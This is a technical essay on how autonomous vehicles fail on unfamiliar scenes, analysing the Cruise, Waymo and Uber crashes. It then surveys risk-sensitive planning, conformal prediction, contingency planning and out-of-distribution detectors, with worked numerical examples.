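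Cruise explained the error to the US road safety regulator in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). As the bus pulled out from a stop ahead, the car's software detected both sections. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section completely hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software wrongly treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The car therefore started braking too late.

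The software could not see the front section of the bus, so it filled in what would normally be there, as a generative model does when it completes a picture. It then gave more weight to that assumption than to the movement of the rear section, which the car was about to hit. A simpler model that treated the rear section as an ordinary bus would probably have done better, because software that follows traffic has to brake when the vehicle ahead slows down.

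The error occurred only if three things happened within a few seconds: both sections of the bus were visible at first, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the car. A test in which a bus only braked in front of the car would not have revealed the problem. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. It updated all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 copies of the driving system. When it described the remedy, Cruise said the error would not recur but did not explain how the new software predicted a bus's movement.

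### A run-over that the software took for a side impact

Cruise's most serious crash happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street against the pedestrian signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over the woman, stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She was severely injured.

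Cruise (2024) published an outside investigation that includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) cautioned that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the investigation's separate timelines and is more critical of the car's behaviour.

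The software's first error came before either collision. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, their predicted paths already showed that the two might collide. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other.

The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, but the software didn't send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact, when it detected something in the space ahead. The car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her.

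Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to send the braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, at about the moment she landed. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before this deadline. Exponent's estimate for human drivers is more convincing. It allowed them two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which would usually be too long to avoid her. Koopman argues that a computer should do better, since the industry promotes its cars as having better sensors and faster reactions.

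The mistake that led to the dragging came after the impact. Cruise's collision detector estimated whether an object had hit the front, rear, left or right of the car, and this estimate helped determine what the car did next. None of these options describes a person underneath the car, but classifying the impact as frontal would have led to an emergency stop, the right response.

The detector located the impact using the object's tracked position just before contact. The car itself blocked the lidar sensors' view of the woman, except for one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an incorrect label in its map led the software to conclude that it was not. About a twentieth of a second after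 stopping, the car began to move again and reached 7.7 mph.

The car had other evidence that something was wrong. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Running over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes, and her body later made a wheel spin. The resulting difference in wheel speeds finally made the software stop the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

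Correctly classifying her as a pedestrian would not have prevented the dragging. According to Exponent, the collision software treated everything except vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable road user, so the problem was her estimated position. It would have made the same mistake with a cyclist it had tracked accurately until the last moment and then misplaced.

Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driving system and stated in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) that a car with the updated collision detector would have stayed where it was. Koopman argues for a broader change. He says the car should not have moved again without approval from Cruise's remote staff, because its software had recently lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had probably struck. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

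### One pickup truck and two collisions

The Waymo case did much less harm. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the traffic lane to its right. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

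A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, but this pickup did not, because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned to one side. Waymo explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck, and that the software may therefore have mispredicted its movement. Waymo did not specify in either document what movement the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, which would have cleared the lane.

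The second collision shows a risk of running the same software in a whole fleet. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake if they approach such a strange sight in the same way, whereas two human drivers might judge it differently. Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February, covering 444 vehicles, all of which had already been updated.

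The way the tow truck was pulling the pickup also contributed, as did the tow truck driver's failure to stop after the first collision. But self-driving cars will encounter badly secured loads and careless drivers. Both cars were approaching from behind, so they could have slowed down and waited.

### Would a different interpretation have helped?

All four situations seem to have had a usable familiar counterpart. The car could have treated the bus as an ordinary braking bus, and the run-over as a frontal collision. The pickup resembled a wide load sticking out into the next lane. The closest case to a scene with no counterpart was the moment when the Nissan threw the woman into the Cruise car's lane, which probably resembled nothing in the training data. Even then, braking for an unidentified obstacle was the right action, but the car braked too late.

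In Tempe, the obvious analogue was a pedestrian, which was one of the software's categories, but choosing that category might not have been enough. The original software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it detected her continuously and kept her in the same category.

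In three of the cases, a cruder prediction might have worked better than the one the software chose. If an object is at position x and moving with velocity v, the simplest guess for its position t seconds later is

x + v · t

This guess doesn't depend on what the object is. In Tempe, it would have shown the woman moving steadily into the car's lane, if the software had kept the earlier positions needed to measure her velocity. It would have shown the gap to the bus closing, if it had been applied to the bus's rear section and updated as the bus slowed. It would also have predicted that the pickup would stay partly in the Waymo cars' lane. The guess would be a poor replacement for normal prediction, because a car relying on it would brake for every pedestrian who walked up to the kerb and stopped. It could still be a useful check when an object's movement doesn't fit its category.

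Keeping a second interpretation open would have helped most after the October 2023 collision. If the software had treated both a side impact and a frontal one as possible, it could have kept the car where it was, which would have been safe in either case but would have blocked a lane. A second interpretation could also have helped in the bus and pickup crashes. If the Cruise software had considered that the hidden front section of the bus might have slowed down, it would have had a reason to brake earlier, and the Waymo cars could have held back until the pickup had left their lane.

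The Tempe crash was different because the software already switched between two interpretations for about a second. It predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane when it classified her as a vehicle, and that she would stay still when it classified her as an unknown object. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, so comparing them would have revealed no danger. But the repeated changes of category were a sign that the software could not identify what was ahead. If Uber had programmed the car to slow down when the category kept changing, it could have started braking 3.8 seconds before the impact.

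Uber's software had a category for unknown objects, which ordinary closed-set classifiers lack. This helped little because the software treated unknown objects as stationary. Cruise's software also failed to identify the woman just before the car hit her, but it braked because something was in the way and might be a vulnerable road user. Koopman counts the braking among the few things that went right that night.

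## Choosing an action when the candidate readings disagree

Keeping a second interpretation open helps only if the car has a rule for choosing an action while both remain possible. Suppose a car's software gives McAllister and colleagues' foreign sign a 90% chance of meaning "go" and a 10% chance of meaning "stop". Driving on when the sign means "stop" carries a penalty of 1,000, in arbitrary units, because it may cause a crash. Stopping when it means "go" carries a penalty of 5, for the delay and the small risk of being hit from behind.

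The single best guess is "go", so a car that relies on it drives on. The expected costs favour stopping:

- driving on: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100
- stopping: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

If p is the probability that "stop" is the correct reading, driving on has the lower expected loss only when 1,000p < 5(1 − p), which means the car must be at least about 99.5% sure of "go". The exact losses are invented, but the choice doesn't depend on them much. If p were 10%, driving on would be the better choice only if the loss from an unnecessary stop were more than about 111, instead of 5.

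Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss depends heavily on the probabilities. If a translator wrongly gives the reading "stop" a probability of 0.1%, driving on appears to have an expected loss of 1 and stopping about 5, so the car drives on. If the correct probability was 10%, the expected loss of driving on is actually 100.

Sampling can also miss unlikely readings. The 2018 system drew 100 pictures per image, so it would miss a reading with a true probability of 0.5% in 61% of cases. It would need about 600 pictures for a 95% chance of drawing that reading at least once.

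### Averaging over the worst cases

The 2018 system's rule for asking for help can miss a small chance of an imminent collision. The system subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean predicted time to a collision, and asks for help if the result is below two seconds. Suppose 2% of the predictions put a collision 1 second away and the other 98% put it 10 seconds away. The mean is 9.82 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.26 seconds. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves 7.3 seconds, so the car continues without asking for help. The multiple would have to exceed about 6.2 before the car asked.

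The rule can also raise a needless alarm. If half the predictions put a collision 5 seconds away and half put it 15 seconds away, the mean is 10 seconds and the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean gives zero, so the car requests help even though no prediction puts a collision closer than 5 seconds away. This happens because the standard deviation counts collisions later than the mean as heavily as earlier ones.

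Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end. It is the average over the worst share α of the outcomes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, write it as

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ

where F⁻¹(τ) is the value that a share τ of the outcomes do not exceed, with low values being bad. In the collision example, the worst 2% of predictions average 1 second, which is well under the two-second limit. The worst 5% include some of the 10-second predictions and average 6.4 seconds, which is over it. CVaR therefore catches the danger only if α is below about 2.3%, and engineers have to choose α without knowing how rare the danger will be.

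Li and colleagues average over the worst 25%, which would give 9.3 seconds here. But they apply CVaR to a reward that subtracts 50 points for a collision, and a penalty that large lowers the average much more than a short time does.

CVaR can also make up for some errors in the probabilities. In the earlier example, the translator wrongly gives a sign a 0.1% chance of meaning "stop". Driving on has an average loss of 100 over the worst 1% of outcomes (0.001 × 1,000 / 0.01), against 5 for stopping, so the car stops. The drawback is that the car also stops at any other sign to which the translator gives more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of meaning "stop". CVaR cannot help if the translator gives "stop" zero probability, or if none of the sampled pictures shows it. A reading with a probability of 0.1% would appear in only about one in ten sets of 100 pictures.

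Sampling futures makes the calculation simple. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) sorts the samples by how far each breaches a safe distance, then penalises the worst. But the worst 2% of 100 samples is only two samples. In the collision example, 13% of sets of 100 samples would contain no one-second collision.

### Planning for the most pessimistic model

An earlier method applies the same caution to disagreement between models. Filos and colleagues proposed robust imitative planning (RIP) in 2020. They trained an ensemble on recorded expert driving. Each member k estimates q_k(y | x), which measures how likely an expert would be to follow plan y in scene x. The worst-case version of RIP chooses the plan whose lowest score is highest:

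y = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

The other version averages the logarithms of the scores instead of taking the minimum. Both also favour plans that end near the destination.

Suppose three models score a swerve at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and all score a gentle slowdown at 0.3. The plain average favours the swerve, 0.60 to 0.30. The worst-case version favours the slowdown, because its lowest score is 0.3 and the swerve's is 0.001. The version that averages logarithms also favours the slowdown, because it ranks plans by their geometric mean, which is 0.09 for the swerve and 0.3 for the slowdown. One very low score can almost rule out a plan under either of these two versions, which may be why they performed similarly.

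To test RIP, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL in the CARLA simulator. The models learned from CARLA's autopilot in one town, then drove through scenes with features missing from that town, such as roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles. The table shows the percentage of trips that reached the destination without a crash or traffic violation.

| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
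|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic member | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| RIP, average | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| RIP, worst case | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The second row shows that an ensemble alone is not enough. When the car chose the plan with the highest score from any single member, it completed 6% of the roundabout trips, against 42% when it judged each plan by its lowest score from any member. The margins of error are wide, up to 23 points in the busy town. In that town, a competing policy that had access to the simulator's true state scored 65.5%, slightly more than either version of RIP, but it did very badly in the other three settings.

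A car that fails at 58% of roundabouts is still far from safe. RIP can also choose only among the plans it evaluates. Searching a library of 64 typical expert paths was 20 times faster than working out a new path and did not hurt performance in familiar scenes, but Filos and colleagues found the library useless in unfamiliar ones.

The variance of the models' scores was also a useful warning signal four seconds before a crash, whereas a single model's score was not. The success rate of AdaRIP, the variant that requests help from an expert, rose with the number of demonstrations, but the model may lose earlier skills as it learns.

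McAllister and Levine worked on both RIP and the translation method, but RIP's ensemble scores plans using the unfamiliar scene itself, without translating it. The objection from 2018 therefore still applies, because if every member gives the same dangerous plan a high score, the lowest score is high too. Filos and colleagues object that projecting unfamiliar inputs back onto familiar ones is not guaranteed to work under arbitrary changes.

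*ControlledShifts* (2026) lists CARNOVEL beside newer tests that hold back certain road shapes, risky situations or combinations of traffic from training. *Shift & Drift* (2026) adds errors in the car's own movements. When these errors persisted over several frames, a diffusion-based planner drifted from the centre of its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic within a few seconds. A planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) stayed in the centre. Planners that already struggled in unfamiliar scenes did even worse with these errors. A plan that every model rates as safe may therefore be a poor choice if small errors in following it add up.

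More recent planners mostly combine the two kinds of caution. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) predicts how each candidate plan would turn out under several future conditions, then ranks the plans by their average outcome, their CVaR and how much the outcome varies between conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a measure of ensemble disagreement based on how much the members' CVaR estimates differ, so that disagreement about good outcomes counts for less. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a simpler form of pessimism, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the ensemble's disagreement from a plan's predicted reward.

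### Sets of readings with a guarantee

These methods all need trustworthy probabilities or scores. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one, even if the classifier's probabilities are poor.

The usual version starts with n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For each one, engineers record how badly the correct label fitted, for instance as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave it. They sort these scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. This becomes the limit. For a new image x, the set C(x) contains every label whose score is within the limit. Then, for the true label y,

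P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

With 999 examples and α at 1%, the limit is the 990th score. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 7%, so the foreign sign gets both "go" and "stop". The car can choose an action that is acceptable for every label in the set, which here is stopping.

When there are two possible labels, *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) interprets a set containing one label as a confident answer, a set containing both as a sign that the input is ambiguous, and an empty set as a sign that neither label fits. An empty set would be a valuable warning for an unknown sign, but a closed-set classifier may never produce one. For example, the petrol-station logo that scored 97.6% for "stop" would get a set containing only "stop".

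The guarantee is also an average over all images. If stop signs make up 1% of signs, the sets could omit "stop" every time it was correct and still reach 99% coverage. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found in tests that the guarantee did not hold for individual groups of classes. It also failed when only the frequency of each class changed.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which is a larger problem for unfamiliar inputs. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the new example has to follow the same distribution as the calibration examples. An OOD input by definition does not. Its score might not rank among the calibration scores as a familiar input's would, so the limit is not reliable for that input.

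The loss of coverage can be large. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) calibrated prediction sets on ordinary photographs to contain the right label 90% of the time, then applied them to sketches of the same kinds of object. Coverage fell to 64%, and to 38% with a method that produces smaller sets. Smaller sets are more useful for driving because they rule out fewer actions, but they tend to lose more coverage when the images change.

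A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which concerns a different application, shows how a guarantee of this kind weakens. Let ρ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − ρ

With α at 10% and ρ at 5%, the formula gives a guarantee of 85%. McAllister and colleagues considered distributions with almost no overlap, for which ρ is close to 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

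One of several repairs researchers have tried is to weight each calibration example by how much more common such inputs are in the new setting than in the old. This works if night scenes were rare in the calibration data, but not if there were none, because then there is no example to give extra weight. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) notes that repairs without labels from the new setting assume "easy" shifts, for which the old data are still informative about the new.

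Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on unlabelled images from the new setting, using the classifier's own guesses as labels. This reduced the loss of coverage on standard image collections but made the prediction sets larger. Their guarantee requires a limit on how far the images have changed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) also gives larger sets to images on which the classifier is less reliable. It kept 90% coverage on a mixture of clean and corrupted photographs, but corruption changes only how the images look and adds no new kind of object.

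*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) makes no assumption about the data. It adjusts the error rate α_t after each prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

Here e_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the permitted error rate, so the next set tends to be larger. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target. This method suits forecasts that can be checked soon and whose errors do little harm. It is less suitable for reading foreign stop signs, where the first evidence of an error may be a crash.

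For a foreign country, the most practical fix may be simply to collect new calibration data, which *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* suggests doing for each setting. Engineers could use labelled photographs of local signs. This would not help with a lost tyre that nobody had photographed.

### When caution brings the car to a halt

A car that always acts on the worst reading may make little progress, because almost any unfamiliar scene has a dangerous reading. It would brake for shadows, drifting bags and decorative signs, and an unnecessary stop in fast traffic can itself cause a crash.

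*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a safety rule for the driving system EnDfuser, which makes the car brake when the speeds of its 128 candidate plans vary too much. On a simulated benchmark with dense traffic, the rule reduced collisions with other vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more trips ran out of time. The overall driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9, a difference well within the noise. In 17 of the 100 moments when the plans varied most, the variation had no visible cause.

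Li and colleagues measured freezing as the share of simulated trips that timed out because the car stopped making progress. The cars had to cross a junction without traffic lights, and in the harder of two tests they turned left through denser traffic than in training. Violations included collisions and broken traffic rules.

| Method | Ordinary traffic: froze (%) | Ordinary traffic: violations (%) | Dense traffic: froze (%) | Dense traffic: violations (%) |
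|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety mechanism | 3.5 | 21.1 | 3.3 | 35.3 |
| Recovery RL | 42.0 | 15.0 | 47.3 | 15.8 |
| USL | 0.0 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| RUDC-T (Li and colleagues) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

Recovery RL switches to a backup policy whenever the estimated risk crosses a threshold, and it froze in almost half the trips. RUDC-T adjusts more gradually. It learns to maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), and an ensemble of five networks estimates how uncertain each decision is. A separate safety filter changes the chosen action only as much as needed to keep a safe distance. The filter is stricter than usual for roughly the most uncertain 5% of decisions and looser for the rest.

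The result suggests that a car can be cautious without freezing often, but some of the trade-off remains. USL, which corrects unsafe actions in another way, froze less than RUDC-T but had at least twice as many violations. The test conditions were also only mildly unfamiliar, with more vehicles of a known kind but no objects or signs that the cars could not identify.

### Keeping a later stop possible

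The car rarely has to choose immediately between going and stopping. It can drive in a way that keeps stopping possible, gather more evidence, and decide later. Engineers call this contingency planning.

Suppose the foreign sign stands at a junction 60 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Braking comfortably, at 3 m/s², it needs 32 metres to stop. It can therefore continue at full speed for 28 metres, or 2.0 seconds, before it has to decide whether to brake. If it immediately starts slowing by 1 m/s each second, it can wait 3.4 seconds, by which point it is 18 metres from the junction. At 15 images a second, the camera takes about 50 more pictures of the sign in that time, and the sign appears up to three times larger in them. If the meaning is still unclear, the car brakes.

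Suppose, in the same units as before, that easing off carries a penalty of 1. There is a probability u that the closer view leaves the sign as ambiguous as it was at first, in which case the car stops. Otherwise, the closer view resolves the ambiguity. The expected penalty is then 1 + 4.5u, compared with 4.5 for stopping immediately. Easing off is better whenever u is below 78%, so it is worth waiting for a closer view even if that view is only moderately informative.

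*CoPlanner* (2025) gives a general form. Its plan has one opening segment that the car will follow whatever happens, then separate continuations after a branching time t_b. A typical planner of this kind minimises

J_shared(y_{0:t_b}) + Σ_i p_i · J_i(y^i_{t_b:T})

The first term is the cost of the shared opening, and the second is the average cost of the continuations, weighted by how likely each reading i is. Safety limits apply to every continuation, even the unlikely ones. The car therefore has to avoid any opening that would be fatal if the worst reading turned out to be true, but it doesn't have to behave as if that reading were true.

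In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with reactive planning, which switches to a fallback after the car has recognised a hazard. When another car might cut in on a motorway, a reactive planner drives normally until the cut-in is evident and then has to brake conservatively. A planner with branches starts with an action that suits both possibilities. Zheng and colleagues argue that it should do so however likely the cut-in seems, until the matter is settled. They give 95% as an example of the probability at which a planner might treat it as settled. That would be far too low for the foreign sign, because the costs above require 99.5%.

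*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies the idea to traffic that the car cannot see. One of its examples is a Waymo car that hit a cyclist hidden behind a delivery truck in San Francisco in February 2024. The planner bases its plan on the most likely course of events, in which nobody emerges from behind the truck. It also calculates every position that a hidden road user could have reached, and it follows the plan only while a safe fallback remains available. In the paper's simulation, this guaranteed that the car avoided collisions, and the car drove faster than one that always planned for the worst case. The guarantee assumes that hidden road users obey the rules and that the car correctly detects everything in view, but the car may not correctly detect an unfamiliar object.

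The number of branches can grow quickly. If five road users might each do three things, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this by looking for one path that keeps a safe distance from all 15 individual possibilities. This is faster to compute but more restrictive, because the path has to be safe even for possibilities that cannot happen together. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) instead allows the plan to split each time an uncertainty is resolved.

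*DriveMind* (2026) comes closest to keeping several readings of a whole scene. It gives each reading a weight and updates the weights as new images arrive. In one example, it began with four readings at 25% each, then moved to 78% for slowing down and 22% for stopping as the importance of a cyclist became clear. The entropy of the weights, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 1.39 to 0.53. A drop in entropy does not prove that the remaining readings are right, because the system may misread a strange object the same way in every image.

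Contingency planning has the same weakness as the expected-cost rule. If every candidate reading of the foreign sign is some version of "go", none of the branches has to end in a stop. Zheng and colleagues define a contingency as a "known unknown", a kind of event that engineers anticipated when they designed the system, without knowing when it would occur. They find that planners often handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, while the handling of unfamiliar inputs still depends heavily on testing.

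## When no counterpart exists

A contingency plan branches into several familiar readings of a scene, and sometimes none of them leads to an acceptable action. Let F be the set of familiar inputs and A(x\*) the set of actions that would be acceptable in the real scene x\*. Under the definition of a usable analogue, the scene has no counterpart if

π(x) ∉ A(x\*) for every x in F

A scene has no counterpart when the policy does something unacceptable whichever familiar picture it receives. Whether a counterpart exists therefore depends on the policy as well as the scene. In the burning tunnel, where an officer waves cars backwards, the set of acceptable actions A(x\*) contains only reversing, so the scene has no counterpart for a policy that never reverses.

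The answer can also change while the car waits. The car can no longer treat a blocked road as a stationary queue if a fire engine comes up behind, because waiting is no longer acceptable. A short stop is acceptable almost everywhere, except where a stationary car is in danger, such as on a railway crossing where a broken-down lorry blocks the way ahead and the only escape is across the verge.

A car can also fail when a counterpart exists but the software doesn't find it. The foreign stop sign has a counterpart, and so did the woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe. Better translation or a better search would help in those cases, and stopping only compensates for not having them. Other inputs, like the black ceiling, are strange but harmless, and the car should keep going when it meets them. An alarm that responds only to strangeness cannot distinguish between these situations.

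Safety engineers instead classify inputs by whether they fall within the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which a company has argued that its system is safe. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to show how this domain differs from what a model has learned. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, even though the model may not recognise the sign because few training images show it. Both signs probably have counterparts. The distinction matters because a company can keep its cars out of China but can't keep them away from rare European signs.

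### Unknown objects on the road

Detectors that mark unknown objects pixel by pixel have improved greatly since image resynthesis. Shoeb and colleagues also scored them on whole objects, because a detector can miss small obstacles and still score well on pixels. Their obstacle test contains 388 obstacles of 31 kinds, and their version of Lost and Found contains 1,709 obstacles of seven kinds. The table again gives false-alarm rates at a setting that catches 95% of obstacle pixels. The object score runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector outlines obstacles more completely and adds fewer false ones.

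| Detector | Obstacle test: false alarms (%) | Obstacle test: object score | Lost and Found: false alarms (%) | Lost and Found: object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR | 0.20 | 78.40 | 100.00 | 72.60 |
| RbA | 0.08 | 57.44 | 22.57 | 59.31 |
| UEM | 0.10 | 43.30 | 1.45 | 46.54 |
| DenseHybrid | 0.24 | 50.72 | 2.12 | 52.33 |
| Maximized Entropy with DINOv2 | 0.99 | 38.92 | 1.15 | 58.80 |
| Dropout | 50.31 | 1.05 | 35.55 | 12.99 |
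| Ensemble | 77.20 | 1.28 | 82.03 | 2.68 |

LR has the best object score on both tests, but its false-alarm rate is 0.2% on one and 100% on the other, Lost and Found. Some obstacle pixels in Lost and Found apparently scored as low as the plainest stretch of road, so any setting sensitive enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels also flags all of the road. An engineer could run LR at a less sensitive setting, but it would then miss parts of some obstacles.

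Even a false-alarm rate of 1% could cause trouble. If 200,000 pixels in an image show road, 1% of them clustered together would fill a square of about 45 by 45 pixels, which the car could mistake for a lost tyre. If the false alarms were scattered, the car could ignore most of them. These benchmarks don't measure how often a detector would make a car brake.

Ensembles and dropout, which both measure disagreement between predictions, come last in the table, probably in part because networks also disagree about ordinary pixels, such as those along the edges of objects. Ensembles were more useful in McAllister and colleagues' tests, where they predicted collisions instead of labelling pixels. But disagreement is still a poor sign of a missing counterpart, because all the models in an ensemble can have the same gap in what they learned. If none of them has learned to reverse, for example, they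 may all propose waiting in the burning tunnel.

Most obstacles in these tests also have a usable counterpart, because a car can brake for a lost tyre or a crate as it would for any other obstacle. The officer in the tunnel belongs to a known category, so a detector of unknown objects would not flag him.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar relation

The lorry carrying traffic lights causes the same difficulty. A lorry with ordinary cargo would be a usable analogue, but an image translator would probably leave the lights in, because lorries and traffic lights both look just as they do in its training images. Elhafsi and colleagues based this scene, and the one with a stop sign on a billboard, on failures of real Tesla cars.

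To detect such a scene, a monitor has to consider it as a whole. One method compares it with stored ordinary scenes in a feature space, where a network has turned each scene into a list of numbers. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a system called AESOP that does this. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

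s(x\*) = −max_i (e_i · e\*) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e\*‖)

Here e\* is the list for the current scene and e_i is the list for the i-th stored scene. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so the score is high when even the closest stored scene is a poor match. AESOP raises an alarm if the score exceeds the level that 95% of ordinary scenes stay below, so about one ordinary scene in twenty sets it off.

Sinha and colleagues tested several monitors on simulated driving scenes from Elhafsi and colleagues. The two text versions in the table received a correct list of the objects in view, as if the car had a perfect object detector. The others used camera images.

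| Monitor | Anomalies caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the object detector's features (Mahalanobis) | 40 | 13 |
| SCOD, a measure of the object detector's uncertainty | 40 | 6 |
| AESOP, text features from MPNet | 69 | 5 |
| AESOP, text features from Mistral | 95 | 5 |
| AESOP, image features from CLIP | 86 | 5 |
| The same, with no stored scenes from the anomaly routes | 99 | 57 |
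| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89 | 10 |

The first two monitors missed most of the anomalies. They monitor the car's object detector, which can correctly detect a traffic light even when the light is being carried on a lorry. Mistral's features did much better because they come from a description of the whole scene, and "a traffic light on a lorry" is an unusual phrase.

The CLIP results show a weakness of using distance in feature space to detect anomalies. CLIP's false-alarm rate was 5% when the stored scenes included ordinary drives along the routes where the anomalies appeared. Without those drives, it rose to 57%, because CLIP's features also record how a street looks, and an unfamiliar street was enough to trigger the alarm. A car using this monitor in a new district would often stop unnecessarily. The text features avoid this problem, but they depend on the object detector detecting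 everything important.

False alarms are harder to tolerate when the events that require a fallback are rare. Suppose one observation in 100,000 requires a fallback. If a monitor catches 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, only about one in 5,300 of its alarms would be correct. The car therefore needs some way to dismiss an alarm without stopping.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

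Better detectors will reduce these errors, but some come from the problem itself. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024; first version 2022) proves that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible under certain conditions. Roughly, a method counts as successful if its error approaches the lowest possible error as the familiar training data grow, whatever unfamiliar data it later receives.

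A simple example shows why this can fail. Suppose a fifth of the familiar images show a dark patch on the road, which is always a shadow, and half of the images the car meets later are unfamiliar. There are two possibilities:

- The unfamiliar images never show dark patches. The best detector accepts every patch and need make no mistakes. If it flags them, it is wrong about 10% of all images, namely the shadows.
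- Every unfamiliar image shows a hole that looks exactly like a shadow. A detector that accepts patches is now wrong about 50% of all images, and one that flags them is wrong about only 10%.

The training images are the same in both cases, so no number of them can show which rule is better. Someone has to choose a rule by making an assumption about what the unfamiliar images will be like.

In this example the familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, since a hole can look just like a shadow. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that learning can also fail without overlap, even under a weaker standard of success that roughly lets the amount of training data needed depend on the case. Intuitively, unfamiliar inputs may sit in gaps between familiar ones that are too narrow for a finite set of examples to reveal.

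Both papers find that detection can be learned in some cases. Fang points out that some conditions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning in several practical settings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* provides algorithms for the cases where learning is possible.

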